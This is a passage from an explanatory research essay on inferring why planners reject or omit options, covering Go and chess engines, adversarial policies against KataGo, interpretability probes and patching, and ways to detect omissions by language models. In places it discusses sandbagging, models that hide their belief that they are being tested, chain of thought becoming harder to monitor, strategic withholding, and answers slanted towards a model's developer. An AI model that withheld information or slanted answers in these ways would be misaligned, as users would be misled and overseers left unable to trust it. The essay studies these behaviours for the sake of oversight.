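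The winning check counts here as a rejected option, because Leela examined about 4.4 million positions after it and scored it as losing. Leela's mistake came later, when its main line had White promote a pawn instead of sacrificing the knight. An observer who looked only at the first move would correctly conclude that Leela had considered the check at length, and might not ask what it had missed further on.

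Maharaj and colleagues then played the check for Leela and had it search from there. It found the forced checkmate after examining 5.5 million positions, only about a quarter more than it had already examined for the check. This is similar to asking the travel assistant about a missing flight by name. Leela found the move's value once its search was restricted to that move, so its earlier neglect was a failure of search. Stockfish needed about 500 million positions to find the same checkmate, though it examines positions much faster.

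These results are from 2021, and both engines have changed since. Stockfish has reached version 19. Leela switched in 2022 to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In *Lc0 Blog Post*, Matovic quotes Leela's developers as saying their best transformer is nearly 300 rating points stronger than their best older network when both play without searching.

A more famous surprise came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the Go champion Lee Sedol after failing to foresee his 78th move. Press coverage reported that AlphaGo's network gave this move a probability of about one in 10,000. In the two-move example, with an assumed shortfall of 0.1, a prior that low would delay the first visit until about 460,000 simulations. But we can't conclude from the low prior alone that AlphaGo never searched the move. It might have searched it briefly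 and misjudged the result, as Leela did. And because this was a move for Lee, if AlphaGo did neglect it, that would tell us only what it predicted Lee would do. An observer who reads an engine's search tree has to separate the engine's own options from its opponent's.

### Repairing a blind spot without changing the goal

If an engine neglects a move because of its training, more training should change which moves it neglects, even if its goal stays the same. KataGo's developers tried this with the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many people consider it the hardest Go problem. One player has a huge group of stones that the other could capture at once, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the game. According to Jane Street, all earlier engines missed many of the key moves.

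KataGo trained for a week, starting about 70% of its practice games from the problem or from variations that people had analysed. The developers never told it which moves people thought were best. In the last few days it began to find one of the strangest moves in the human solution. It also suggested new moves along the main line that turned a three-point win for Black into a win for White by one or two points.

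KataGo's goal was to win both before and after that week, so a change of goal can't explain why it started considering these moves. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the shape is so rare in ordinary games that a normally trained engine badly misjudges it. The repair was incomplete, and in some lines KataGo still needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

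Training can also target a single neglected move. *Experimental Neural Nets*, a page of trial networks for KataGo, describes "hint" positions, in which the engine has to search a potentially good but unexpected move more deeply. The engine still evaluates whether the move is good.

Users analysing a game can sometimes get around a blind spot in KataGo by playing a few moves into a variation until the engine finds what it had missed, then stepping back to the earlier position. An optional feature in KataGo's *Experimental Eval Cache, Bugfixes* (2025) makes the engine much more likely to retain what it found when they step back.

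More training may also create blind spots. A Go player posting as sunshower found a position in which KataGo's highest-rated network of its size still suggested a losing blunder after more than 500,000 simulations, although an earlier network handled it correctly. The position involved a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early. Different versions of an engine can overlook different moves while pursuing the same goal.

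### Positions that superhuman engines misjudge

Researchers found the best-known failures of Go engines by deliberately searching for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo. The most successful won 97% of its games against one version of KataGo, even though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses.

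The main weakness involves groups of stones that form loops. Wu suggests that KataGo has learned a rule of thumb about which groups will survive that works for ordinary groups but fails for loops, which are rare in its training games. People can also find such shapes confusing at first, but usually understand them after a short explanation.

Here the engine's main problem is how it judges positions, so visiting more of them doesn't necessarily help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-made examples of the problem positions to KataGo's training. The second ran nine rounds of training in which an engine learned to beat an attacker, then the attacker learned to beat the engine. The third was a new engine built with a transformer, in case the older type of network was causing the problem. The first two defences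 worked well against attacks the engines had trained on, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-made training positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

In these games, the defended engines ran 65,536 simulations per move, about a thousand times as many as KataGo needs for superhuman play. Extra search did stop some other attackers. One beat the engine from the nine-round defence in 81% of games when the engine ran 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% when the engine ran 4,096.

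Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. A version of KataGo with 512 simulations per move lost 91% of its games to an opponent that induced it to give away two stones for no benefit. Giving them away was a mistake, since KataGo does not aim to lose, but someone watching these games could easily suspect it of losing on purpose, which for a language model would count as sandbagging.

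Later work has reduced the problem without solving it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a transformer with the older type of network, which processes the board mainly in small neighbourhoods. On their measure, the chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. However, they calculated this from 24 games supplied by earlier researchers and didn't train a new attacker against their network. Tseng and colleagues' defended engines also did well until they faced a newly trained attacker.

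In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, since loops can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover them all. KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026, and the new networks are stronger. They may still be vulnerable to these attacks, because KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the first attackers, and a transformer didn't protect Tseng and colleagues' engine.

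## Can a network's internal activity show why a plan was rejected?

A search tree shows which moves a game engine examined and how it scored them, but not the reasons for the scores. Leela examined millions of positions after the winning check in Plaskett's puzzle and scored them as losing. It might have done so because White had fewer pieces, because White's king was exposed, or for a reason chess players have no word for.

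The reasons for rejecting a plan matter to an observer trying to infer the planner's goal. A travel assistant might give a cheap direct flight a low score because of the refund terms or because the airline pays no commission. In engines like Leela, a neural network produces the scores, so researchers have looked for the reasons in its internal activity, the numbers it computes in turning a board position into an output.

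### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

The standard tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's internal activity. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in a network that had learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 blocks of computation, and each block outputs a long list of numbers. Suppose we want to know whether the fifth block's output contains the information that a player still has both bishops. We take many positions, label each one yes or no, and choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label:

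prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the block's numbers, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also converts this sum into a probability. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero. Training the probe doesn't change the network. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

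A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the concept, because some concepts are easy to work out from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained comparison probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, these comparison probes did poorly, while probes on AlphaZero improved rapidly after about 32,000 training steps, so training had made the information easier to read.

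But a network can contain information without using it. The chess engine Stockfish has a measure called imbalance, which scores particular combinations of pieces. Probes could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from its last one. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six Stockfish measures, imbalance contributed almost nothing. An observer who had probed only the early blocks might have wrongly included imbalance among AlphaZero's reasons. A probe for sandbagging in a language model could mislead in the same way.

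The same kind of prediction gives a rough idea of what AlphaZero values in a position. Using only the difference in the number of each type of piece, McGrath and colleagues found that piece values settled close to those beginners learn. The number and type of pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and piece mobility became important later. These results are averages over many positions, though, and AlphaZero may reject a particular move for a reason that seldom matters elsewhere.

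### Comparing the chosen line with worse ones

To find the reasons for particular choices, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the lines AlphaZero preferred with lines it had searched and liked less. The search uses the PUCT formula, and each line of play in it is a rollout. The method has four steps:

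1. From one position, take the rollout AlphaZero prefers and a worse one from the same search tree.
2. Record the network's activity at every position along both lines.
3. Look for a vector, meaning a list with one weight for each number in the activity, that scores the preferred line higher than the worse one at every step.
4. Of all the vectors that do this, choose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs.

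In symbols, let z⁺ₜ be the activity t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activity t moves into the worse one. The vector v should minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity consists of just three numbers and the lines are two moves long.

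| Position | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one move | 3, 4, 1 | 1, 4, 2 | 2, 0, −1 |
| After two moves | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 2, −1, 0 |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 higher at each step. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number. The vector (0, −1, −1) also works, but its total weight is four times as large. Schut and colleagues prefer small vectors because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge, with nothing irrelevant in it.

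When a plan is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality, so that the preferred line has to score lower. Schut and colleagues leave out pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compare the preferred line with worse ones that branch off a few moves later. This adds inequalities and makes a meaningless vector less likely to satisfy them all.

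Reversing the inequality turns v into −v, so the calculation can't distinguish a plan that seeks something from one that avoids its opposite. Similarly, behaviour alone can't distinguish a shopper who likes bargains from one who hates them and chooses badly. An observer has to look at the positions to decide which description makes more sense.

Finding a vector isn't strong evidence of a reason. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied contains 16,384 numbers, far more than there are steps in a line of play. With so many weights to adjust, researchers can nearly always find a vector that satisfies the inequalities, even if the lines differ only in ways that don't matter. A better test is whether the vector also works on examples they didn't use to find it.

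Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled, and report that it found high-quality vectors without much data. New concepts have no labels to check against, so the researchers needed a different test for them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's reasons to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that people didn't know. They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, then applied two filters to the resulting concepts.

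The first filter tested whether another player could learn the concept from examples. Schut and colleagues looked for other positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a worse one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

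A student trained on examples of a concept improved much more at that concept than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, it also improved more than the other student on random positions, so the examples may have taught it more than that concept.

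The second filter tested whether the concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 vectors passed both filters.

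These filters suit a search for new chess ideas, but they could remove the reasons an observer most wants to know. If AlphaZero rejected a move because it would lose the queen, that reason is real but not new, and even a weak student would already know it. Someone investigating a travel assistant would want to find ordinary reasons such as price and commission.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

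| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three, and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because so few people took part. The researchers also point out that studying AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied equally strange moves from unrelated concepts would have helped rule this out.

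In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn hadn't moved.

The full lines show that AlphaZero also planned to put the bishop on the grandmaster's square, but only after Black had moved the pawn. An observer who saw only the first moves might think it had rejected that square. So the comparison can explain a rejection much better than the scores can. Still, weakening the king's protection is a means to winning, and Schut and colleagues assume throughout that winning is the final goal.

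If an engine's designers had instead rewarded it for capturing queens, its preferred lines would also contain many queen captures. A vector for capturing queens could therefore come from either engine. To tell them apart, an observer would need positions in which capturing the queen loses the game. The engine rewarded for winning should reject the capture there, while the other should still make it.

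### Lines the search never reached

This method needs the network's activity along both lines, so it can explain why AlphaZero rejected a line but not why it never visited one. An observer could run the network on the position after an unvisited move, but that would only show how the engine would have judged the move.

Some lines in the tree are hard to classify. Schut and colleagues count a line as worse if it has a lower value or fewer visits, but a line may have few visits mainly because its first move had a low prior probability.

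A move's prior can depend partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. They compared the prior probabilities for Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Many players today consider two of the possible replies equally good.

| Training run | Prior for moving the knight to f6 | Prior for moving the pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
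| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

All four networks had the same goal and training method. Of the first two, one nearly ignores the knight move and the other nearly ignores the pawn move because they started with different random weights and then played different practice games. An observer who compared them might mistakenly look for the explanation in their values. Training a planner several times could therefore help an observer identify omissions that have nothing to do with its goal.

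### Looking ahead without a search tree

AlphaZero's search tree lists the lines it rejected, but some networks seem to plan without a search tree. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of such planning when they trained a probe to predict Stockfish's score for a position. In 12 of the probe's worst errors, it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network had already taken the capture into account, while Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search.

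In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess engine Leela with its search switched off, using only the network that proposes moves. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network outputs only the knight move, and the researchers tested whether it had also represented the rook move.

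Leela's network has a separate list of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can study h4 on its own. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where it rated the winning move lower. They copied the activity for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and let that run finish. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the winning move, the original activity at that square must have held information used to choose it. Researchers call this method activation patching.

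Halfway through the network, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. On average, patching it in the tenth of 15 layers had an effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

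Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the one number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped the network from working out what the piece could do after its third move, which had at least as large an effect in 60% of those puzzles.

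When Leela had solved the puzzle, a probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Leela's internal activity therefore contains information about the third move. The interventions show that Leela also uses this information, which is the evidence missing from the imbalance example.

These experiments involved only lines that Leela went on to play. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve but a weaker version couldn't. They left out Leela's failures because, even if it had been looking ahead along some other line, they wouldn't have known which line to look for. Similarly, an observer has to think of a rejected plan before they can test whether the network represented it.

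In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How it does this varies a lot between positions. But a network can represent two sequences without comparing their outcomes to choose between them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles in which the network seems to find the right move and then lose it. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles to see whether the network's look-ahead fails or something else overrides it. The paper concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead.

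Someone might work out that the back road is quicker today and then turn onto the motorway out of habit. If networks do something similar, an observer who finds a good plan in a network's activity and sees the network choose another can be wrong to conclude that it rated the first plan worse. The observer should also check whether the network favours the chosen move in similar-looking positions where that move is a mistake. If it does, habit is a more likely explanation than a different goal.

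### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a marked square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. This makes planning useful. Each box also has to follow a path across the board, so researchers can check a suspected plan against the player's next moves.

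In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban. The network was model-free, meaning its designers hadn't given it a way to simulate the results of its moves, or a search procedure like AlphaZero's. The researchers first used probes to look for concepts a planner would need. Then they examined how plans formed in the network's activity, and changed that activity to see whether the network's behaviour changed too.

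It did, so these plans helped determine what the network did. They also appeared at about the same stage of training as another sign of planning: the network played better when it had more time to compute before moving. Bush and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that such agents can learn to plan.

The network's planning closely resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. In Sokoban, one part of a plan might begin at a box and another at a marked square. The network seemed to extend many such parts in parallel.

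This makes a dropped plan harder to interpret than a rejected line in AlphaZero's tree. Suppose the network begins to trace a path from a box towards the left-hand square, but the box ends up on the right-hand one. The network may have completed both routes and preferred the second. Or the path to the left may never have met a path traced back from that square, in which case there was no complete plan to reject. We could learn something about the network's preferences in the first case, but only about the warehouse's layout in the second.

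The interventions showed that plans in the network's activity affect its behaviour, but the evidence about how it searches comes from a qualitative analysis. To learn why the network dropped the path to the left, a researcher could strengthen the activity representing that path. If the network then pushes the box left and solves the puzzle, the path was at least workable, and the researcher can ask what favoured the other one. If the box gets stuck, the researcher doesn't need a preference to explain why the network dropped the path.

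### Candidate rhymes in a language model

Although language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's activity represented the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line.

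The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity representing that word, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So the model had a second option available, although a reader who saw only the finished poem wouldn't have known.

The experiment reveals the model's second choice but not why the model preferred "rabbit". It may have chosen "rabbit" because the first line mentioned a carrot, or because it has seen the word more often in verse. It may not have compared two complete lines. A researcher could use the same method on a travel assistant, suppressing its representation of a sponsored flight to see which flight it recommends instead. That would help show which options the assistant considered, but not why it preferred the sponsored one.

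### Translating activity into words

The methods so far work best when a researcher already has some idea what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool that translates a language model's activity into ordinary text. In principle, it could reveal a rejected plan that the researcher hadn't thought of.

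The tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of the model's activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the two parts together for making the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original. A vague description contains too little information to rebuild the activity accurately, so training should make the descriptions more informative.

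Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this happened in three Claude models. The descriptions included facts about users that the model could have inferred from the conversation, such as their occupation. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They checked these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

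However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Suppose a travel assistant drops a flight because the airline pays no commission, and the tool's description mentions the flight but gives its early departure as the reason. If the second part can still rebuild nearly the same activity from that description, training will barely penalize the mistake. An observer might then accept a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

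Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's models, has since moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

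A model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can compare plans without writing them down, the plans it rejects may appear only in its internal activity.

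An observer who doesn't fully trust a translation of a network's activity into words can still use it to choose an experiment. Suppose a travel assistant leaves out a cheap flight, and the translation of its activity mentions commission. The observer can set the same commission for every airline and repeat the request. If the assistant now recommends the flight, commission was probably part of the reason it was left out. If the assistant still leaves it out, the observer can try changing something else, such as the departure time.

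## How can an omission by a language model be detected?

Most people who use a language model see only its answers and can't inspect its internal activity. Every answer leaves out nearly everything the model could have written, so an observer needs a standard for what the answer could have contained before calling something an omission. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive people, defines omission as failing to provide relevant true information. It separates ordinary omissions, such as missing context, from strategic withholding that protects a goal. An observer has to establish that something is missing before asking which kind of omission it is.

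### Four standards for what is missing

Suppose a traveller suspects that a travel assistant is leaving out cheap flights. The traveller could compare its answers with:

- a reference list, such as every flight on sale that day;
- the answers that other models give to the same request;
- the assistant's own reasoning text, if the traveller can see it;
- the assistant's own answers when the traveller repeats or rewords the request.

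The most direct way to detect an omission is to compare the model's output with a reference list. This suits flights because someone could in principle list them all. Complete lists are harder to make for other subjects, and even a list by experts may have gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger collection more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. An auditor who used those notes as the standard would overlook whatever the clinicians had left out.

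Someone also has to decide which items on the list matter, because a short note can reasonably leave out a lot. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same details, the grades agreed barely more often than by chance. Models that followed written criteria agreed much more.

### How many times to ask

Language models generate text partly at random, so a flight missing from one answer may appear in the next. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request.

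Suppose the assistant mentions a particular flight with probability p each time, and its answers are independent. The probability that it never mentions the flight in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that 30 answers without a mention leave plausible, we can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095.

The assistant might therefore still mention the flight up to about 10% of the time. This 95% bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers.

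| Answers, none mentioning the flight | Highest plausible rate of mention (95% bound) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 3% | about 2 in 10 billion |

If the assistant mentions the flight 20% of the time, the probability that it omits the flight 30 times in a row is 0.0012. But an observer usually doesn't know how often the assistant would mention the flight without the suspected motive. It might rarely mention this flight anyway, because there are so many others.

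A tester can detect the omission by asking the same question with and without the sponsor. Suppose the flight appears in 6 of 30 answers when no airline is a sponsor and in none of 30 when a rival airline is. If sponsorship made no difference, all six mentions would fall in the no-sponsor group only about 1.2% of the time.

Each request should start a new conversation, since an assistant that remembers its earlier answers may repeat them. As with the ten missing flights, an option's absence from every answer shows that the omission is reliable but not what causes it.

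### Changing one detail of the question

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question can reveal a bias even if nobody knows the right answer. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues had a user ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mention that they were thinking of investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI. The correct probability can't depend on which company the user has in mind.

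Another of their tests comes closer to testing for omission. A user is thinking of moving to a less interesting job at another company and asks for research papers on how much interesting work matters. Claude models' answers gave interesting work more or less importance depending on which companies the user named. Someone who reads only one answer can't tell if the model has left out research that doesn't suit its developer.

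A model that would slant its answers to benefit a company it favors may still treat both versions alike if it favors neither company. The method also needs a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and a request for general advice on investing in AI companies has no obvious detail to change. Betley and colleagues suspect that models are biased in such cases too, although many of the biases they measured were small.

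### Comparing models with one another

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, looked for omissions by comparing models' answers with one another. They analysed 156,486 replies in which 14 models described 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. The request was always "Tell me about" followed by the person's name.

They counted three kinds of refusal: error messages, preset replies that appeared word for word in many answers, and refusals that the model wrote itself. To measure selective omission, they had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check each description against lists of human rights, international crimes and United Nations development goals. For each item, Gemini judged whether the description credited the person with advancing it, accused them of harming it, both or neither. If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description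 included a particular accusation or piece of praise, leaving it out counted as a selective omission.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column covers the 641 people whom at least 80% of the models accused of the same crime. It combines results that Noels and colleagues report by region.

| Model (developer's country) | Refusals in English | Highest refusal rate in another language | Accused people for whom it left out an agreed crime, in English |
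|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US) | 0.2% | 2.6% (Chinese) | 10% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 0.4% | 3.6% (Chinese) | 10% |
| Mistral Large (France) | 1.6% | 5.3% (Arabic) | 7% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 (China) | 0.3% | 3.1% (Arabic) | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | 0.4% | 11.1% (Arabic) | 9% |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | 5.8% | 1.3% (Chinese) | 18% |
| GigaChat (Russia) | 7.5% | 33.5% (Russian) | 7% |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | 11.6% | 27.0% (Russian) | 9% |

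The Russian models refused far more often than the others, especially in Russian. Omission rates differed less, except that Wenxiaoyan left out agreed crimes about twice as often as most models. But the analysis doesn't adjust for length, so Wenxiaoyan's shorter answers may explain some of its omissions.

Refusals also distort the comparison, since a model that refuses to describe someone can't leave anything out. YandexGPT omitted an agreed crime for only 1 of 47 people born in Russia, while GPT-4o did so for 11. But across all its languages, YandexGPT refused 30.5% of requests about people born in Russia, compared with 1.8% for GPT-4o, so its lower omission count doesn't show that it was franker about them.

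For people born in China, the numbers are too small to support any conclusion. Models agreed on a crime for only nine of them, so one person changes a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points.

The bigger problem is that models can agree and still be wrong. If every model learned from text that leaves out a massacre, none will mention it and the method will find no omission. Most of the 14 models are Western, and Noels and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate omissions by the non-Western models, which might have been describing the person from a different point of view.

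### Comparing an answer with the reasoning before it

When a model's chain of thought is visible, an observer can check it for things that the answer leaves out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had censored, and asked the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each as a social issue in China. As a baseline, they also asked for comments on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021.

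For 12 of the sensitive topics, the reply was an error message or blank. For the others, Qiu and colleagues split the topic into keywords and calculated

relevance score = 100 × keywords in the answer / keywords in the reasoning.

The score was zero in 72 cases (about 11%), because the reasoning used at least one keyword and the answer used none. Most of these cases involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. None of the baseline topics scored zero.

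Twenty topics are too few for that last result to mean much. If DeepSeek-R1 dropped all the keywords from 11% of its answers on harmless topics, a sample of 20 would still include no such answers about one time in ten. The baseline requests also left out the words "in China", so they differed from the others in more than sensitivity. The full range of relevance scores is better evidence. These scores were significantly lower for sensitive topics, both for particular events and for general issues.

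Matching keywords is also crude. It might give a zero to an answer that discusses a protest at length but calls it "the incident", and a high score to one that repeats the name of the protest and then changes the subject.

Qiu and colleagues tried to reconstruct what DeepSeek-R1 would have answered if nothing had interfered. They gave its reasoning text, word for word, to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the reply as the expected answer. They then compared the words in the expected and actual answers. For topics about particular events, "transparency" was among the words that often appeared only in the expected answer.

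The missing words also included "dimension", "objective", "core", "suggestion" and "improve". DeepSeek-V3 received a passage of reasoning with no question attached, and it may sometimes have responded by reviewing the passage. If so, some of the missing words come from the way DeepSeek-V3 writes reviews, and DeepSeek-R1 never suppressed them. DeepSeek-V3 may also avoid the same subjects as DeepSeek-R1, which would hide real omissions.

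A chain of thought may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising down to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. An observer comparing this reasoning with the answer would find no admission of bias in either.

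Conversely, a model that leaves part of its reasoning out of its answer hasn't necessarily hidden it deliberately. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a model advising on a research investment at a company whose chief executive would earn a bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In its reasoning, the model calculated that an extra $75,000 would bring income to $9,845,000. It didn't mention the bonus in its explanation, but it also left out a remark from its reasoning that the bonus should not be the main consideration. The explanation was shorter than the reasoning, so it had to leave something out, and the paper concludes that the omission doesn't establish deliberate concealment.

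### Models often fail to notice what is missing

An auditor with 156,486 answers can't read them all, so another model usually does. But models are much better at spotting errors in a text than omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The score combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its reported items that were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and no model scored above 40% on changes to computer code. Three of the models also looked for lines the researchers had inserted, and scored nearly 99.5% on poetry and at least 86% on code.

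Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But an auditor looking for omissions doesn't know where to put the markers.

Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on 452 pictures from which someone had removed an essential part of an object. The models correctly reported that the part wasn't visible in 40% to 70% of the pictures, while people did so in 98%. When a model was wrong, it more often called the missing part clearly visible than hard to see. All nine models failed on 16% of the pictures, so taking a vote among them wouldn't have helped with those.

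Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in models that check clinical notes. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and had the models score each note. When the error was something added or altered, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the setup of the check. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't solve the problem.

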